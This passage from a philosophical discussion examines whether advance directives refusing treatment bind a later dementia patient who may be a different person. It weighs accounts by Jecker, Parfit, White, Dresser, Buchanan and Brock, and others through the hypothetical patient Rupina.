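He accepts that the resulting view is hard to believe. It implies that rights over a former body can justify "causing the death of a person with full moral status against her will". He also defends a more modest conclusion, that these rights support a directive if following it would cause no death, or only the death of someone who is not a person.

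Persad lets the signer demand only what she could have demanded if her body were in a permanent coma. She can refuse to let anyone move it to another town, but she can't authorise someone to have sex with it, because that would take advantage of her successor's presence. This limit is appealing, but it doesn't protect Rupina, because a refusal of antibiotics passes the test. Rupina's own history in the body also grows every year, and if living in a body for a long time helps to create a right to it, a successor who has lived there for ten years should have a considerable claim.

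### Predecessors and relatives

Jecker (2016), in *Advance Care Planning*, bases the signer's authority on a special relationship between the signer and the later patient. The later patient lives in the signer's home, sees her friends and her doctor, belongs to her family and spends her money. Jecker thinks this makes the signer more like a close relative than a stranger, and relatives often decide for patients who can't decide for themselves.

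Jecker herself raises the objection that the successor has feelings and a point of view that seem to take precedence over the wishes of someone who is gone. She answers that nobody who decides for a patient can experience the patient's point of view, so this can't disqualify the signer in particular. However, a husband or daughter can at least see that Rupina is frightened, while the signer never met her. Relatives also have authority because we expect them to look after the patient, and a husband who let his wife die to satisfy a wish of his own would lose that authority.

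The values that Jecker recommends may lead to different decisions. *Prudence*, in her modified sense, means caring about a successor's interests as one would care about one's own future. Jecker says it would be imprudent to do something the successor has reason to reject, which suggests treating Rupina. *Integrity* means fitting the stages of a life into a meaningful whole, and Jecker suggests that an early death might give Rupina's story a better ending. But if Rupina is a different person, it is unclear why she should die to complete somebody else's story. Jecker answers that the two share a single "narrative self". This restores much of the unity that Dresser denied, so Jecker's argument no longer shows that a directive can bind someone who really is a different person.

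### Promises to someone who has gone

Another defence of directives appeals to the doctor's obligations. Doctors and patients have something like a contract, in which doctors agree to respect patients' decisions about treatment. A directive resembles a life insurance policy, which takes effect only once the person who bought it has died. Society also continues to treat the patient as the person who signed the directive. She has the same passport, and her husband remains her husband even if she becomes permanently unconscious.

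Parfit described a case in which a promise to ignore someone's later wishes has force. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will give it away, which only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to cancel the document. She may feel that he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man he used to be.

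Suppose the young man had instead made her promise to withhold medicine from the middle-aged one. If they are two people, she should break the promise, because promising one person to let another die doesn't create a duty to do it. For the same reason, a doctor's contract with the signer can't remove his duties to Rupina. The promise can matter in smaller things, such as where the signer's paintings should hang. Society treats the two women as the same person, which is a good reason to pay Rupina's bills from the signer's account. It is weaker support for following a directive that would harm Rupina, because paying her bills does her no harm.

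### Why directives deserve respect

Elisabeth Furberg argued in 2012 that whether and how identity matters to a directive depends on why we should respect directives. White develops a similar idea using T. M. Scanlon's account of why people value making their own choices. A choice can have *instrumental* value, because you are likely to know what will suit you. It can have *representative* value, because it expresses your tastes and convictions, as when you choose a present for your husband yourself. It can also have *symbolic* value, because others treat you as someone with the standing to decide. White argues that the right to decide for oneself, which goes with symbolic value, applies only if the patient is the same person, while a choice's instrumental value depends on psychological connectedness, whether or not identity continues.

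The table applies Furberg's idea to five reasons for respecting a directive that refuses life-saving treatment when the patient is conscious and content but can no longer make the decision herself.

| Reason to respect the directive | Same individual | Different person | Different individual, not a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the patient's good | Weak if she has changed a lot | Equally weak | Weak |
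| The signer's critical interests | May be decisive | Count, but less than the patient's life | Count, and may prevail if the patient has little to lose |
| Self-government | Binding, if it extends to dementia | No authority | No authority |
| Rights over the body | Binding, if she can no longer cancel the refusal | A claim, but not to the patient's life | A stronger claim, limited by the patient's welfare |
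| Assurance to people who write directives | A reason to follow it | Too weak to justify her death | A reason to follow it if the patient loses little |

Whether Rupina is the person who signed the directive makes no difference to its value as *evidence* of what is good for her. Even if she is the signer, a friend who shares her present tastes may judge that better than she did when she signed. If she is someone else, the signer's opinion is still useful to the extent that their tastes are alike. If a patient is not a person, what is good for her is simpler, mostly comfort and enjoyment, and her carers can judge that better by watching her than by reading a document.

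*Critical interests* matter most if the patient is the same individual. Dworkin could then say that an early death is better for Rupina herself, though Hawkins would deny it. If Rupina is a different person, the signer's interests resemble those of the dead, and they can hardly outweigh a living person's interest in staying alive. The signer's main interest was that her life not end with dementia, and that may not be at stake. If Dresser is right, she ceased to exist before the worst of it, and someone else lived through the rest. She may still have cared about her family's money or about how people would remember her. Those interests could outweigh the interests of a successor who was barely conscious, but probably not those of one who enjoyed her days.

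Whether the later patient is the same person matters most if a directive's authority comes from *self-government*. If Rupina signed the directive, she was deciding about her own life, and it binds her doctors if precedent autonomy extends to dementia. If someone else signed it, following it means letting that person govern Rupina. This is still a problem if the successor isn't a person, because a right to run one's own life doesn't include a right to run another creature's. Any authority over such a successor must have a different source, such as Buchanan and Brock's property right.

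If Rupina and the signer are one individual, there is only one right over the body. She used it when she signed, and the only question is whether she can still take the refusal back. If they are two people, Persad may be right that the signer keeps some claim, but the case of Julia suggests that this claim does not extend to letting the body's current occupant die. A successor who is not a person would have no right equal to the signer's, but she could still suffer or lose pleasures, and this limits what anyone may do with the body she lives in.

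The value of assurance doesn't depend on identity, because people who sign directives want them followed whichever theory of identity is right. But a practice that reassures one group of people shouldn't lead to the deaths of others, as this one would if patients like Rupina are new people. If she is the signer, the people who bear the burdens of the practice are usually those who wanted it. If the successor isn't a person, the case falls between these two and depends on how much she would lose.

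Dresser's argument is therefore strongest against defences of directives based on self-government, and against Dworkin's claim that following a directive is good for the patient. It doesn't weaken the view that directives are only evidence, since psychological change already made that evidence weaker.

### When it is the same person

Proving that Rupina is the signer would remove Dresser's objection, but it would not show that the directive binds. Pattinson imagines Evan, a sedentary vegan with a heart condition who refuses in advance to have a valve from an animal. A brain injury then causes permanent memory loss. Afterwards the patient identifies as a woman, takes the name Eve, eats meat and exercises a lot. When she needs a new valve, she chooses an animal one because a mechanical valve would limit her exercise. Her doctors judge her competent to decide. Under English law, her choice prevails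 whether or not she is the same person as Evan. She is still legally responsible for Evan's debts and crimes, even though his refusal no longer applies.

Unlike Eve, the patient Buchanan and Brock describe can't make her own decision. A stroke has left her mentally disabled, but she is happy, wants to live, and is clearly the same person who refused antibiotics in advance. She now has pneumonia and lacks the capacity to cancel her refusal. Buchanan and Brock thought her case challenged the idea that directives have absolute authority. White's explanation is that, when she signed, she was in a poor position to judge what would be good for her after the stroke. Someone who believes in an entitlement to decide can set that explanation aside, but still needs an argument about how long the entitlement lasts and who can cancel it, because her being the same person doesn't settle either question.

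Buchanan and Brock gave four reasons why a directive may carry less weight than a choice a patient makes at the time, even if she is the same person throughout. Better treatments may have appeared since she signed. Her interests may have changed in ways she didn't foresee. She may have chosen rashly, with nobody there to question her when the time came. Or she may have been wrong about what her condition would be like. Gligorov and Vitrano think the first three don't apply to Margo, and that whether the last applies depends on whether she was wrong about her quality of life or valued independence more than contentment.

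They propose asking how psychologically similar the patient is to the person who signed the directive, rather than whether they are the same person. If the two are different enough, doctors should question the directive and perhaps set it aside. This avoids the metaphysics of identity, and it fits patients like Rupina who now want something else. But a permanently unconscious woman has no beliefs, desires or values, so she isn't similar to the person who signed either, and few people would ignore her directive for that reason. The proposal needs a further condition, such as that the patient now has wishes or enjoyments that the directive would frustrate. With that condition added, those wishes and enjoyments seem to be the main reason to question the directive, and we still have to decide how much they count against what the patient chose before.
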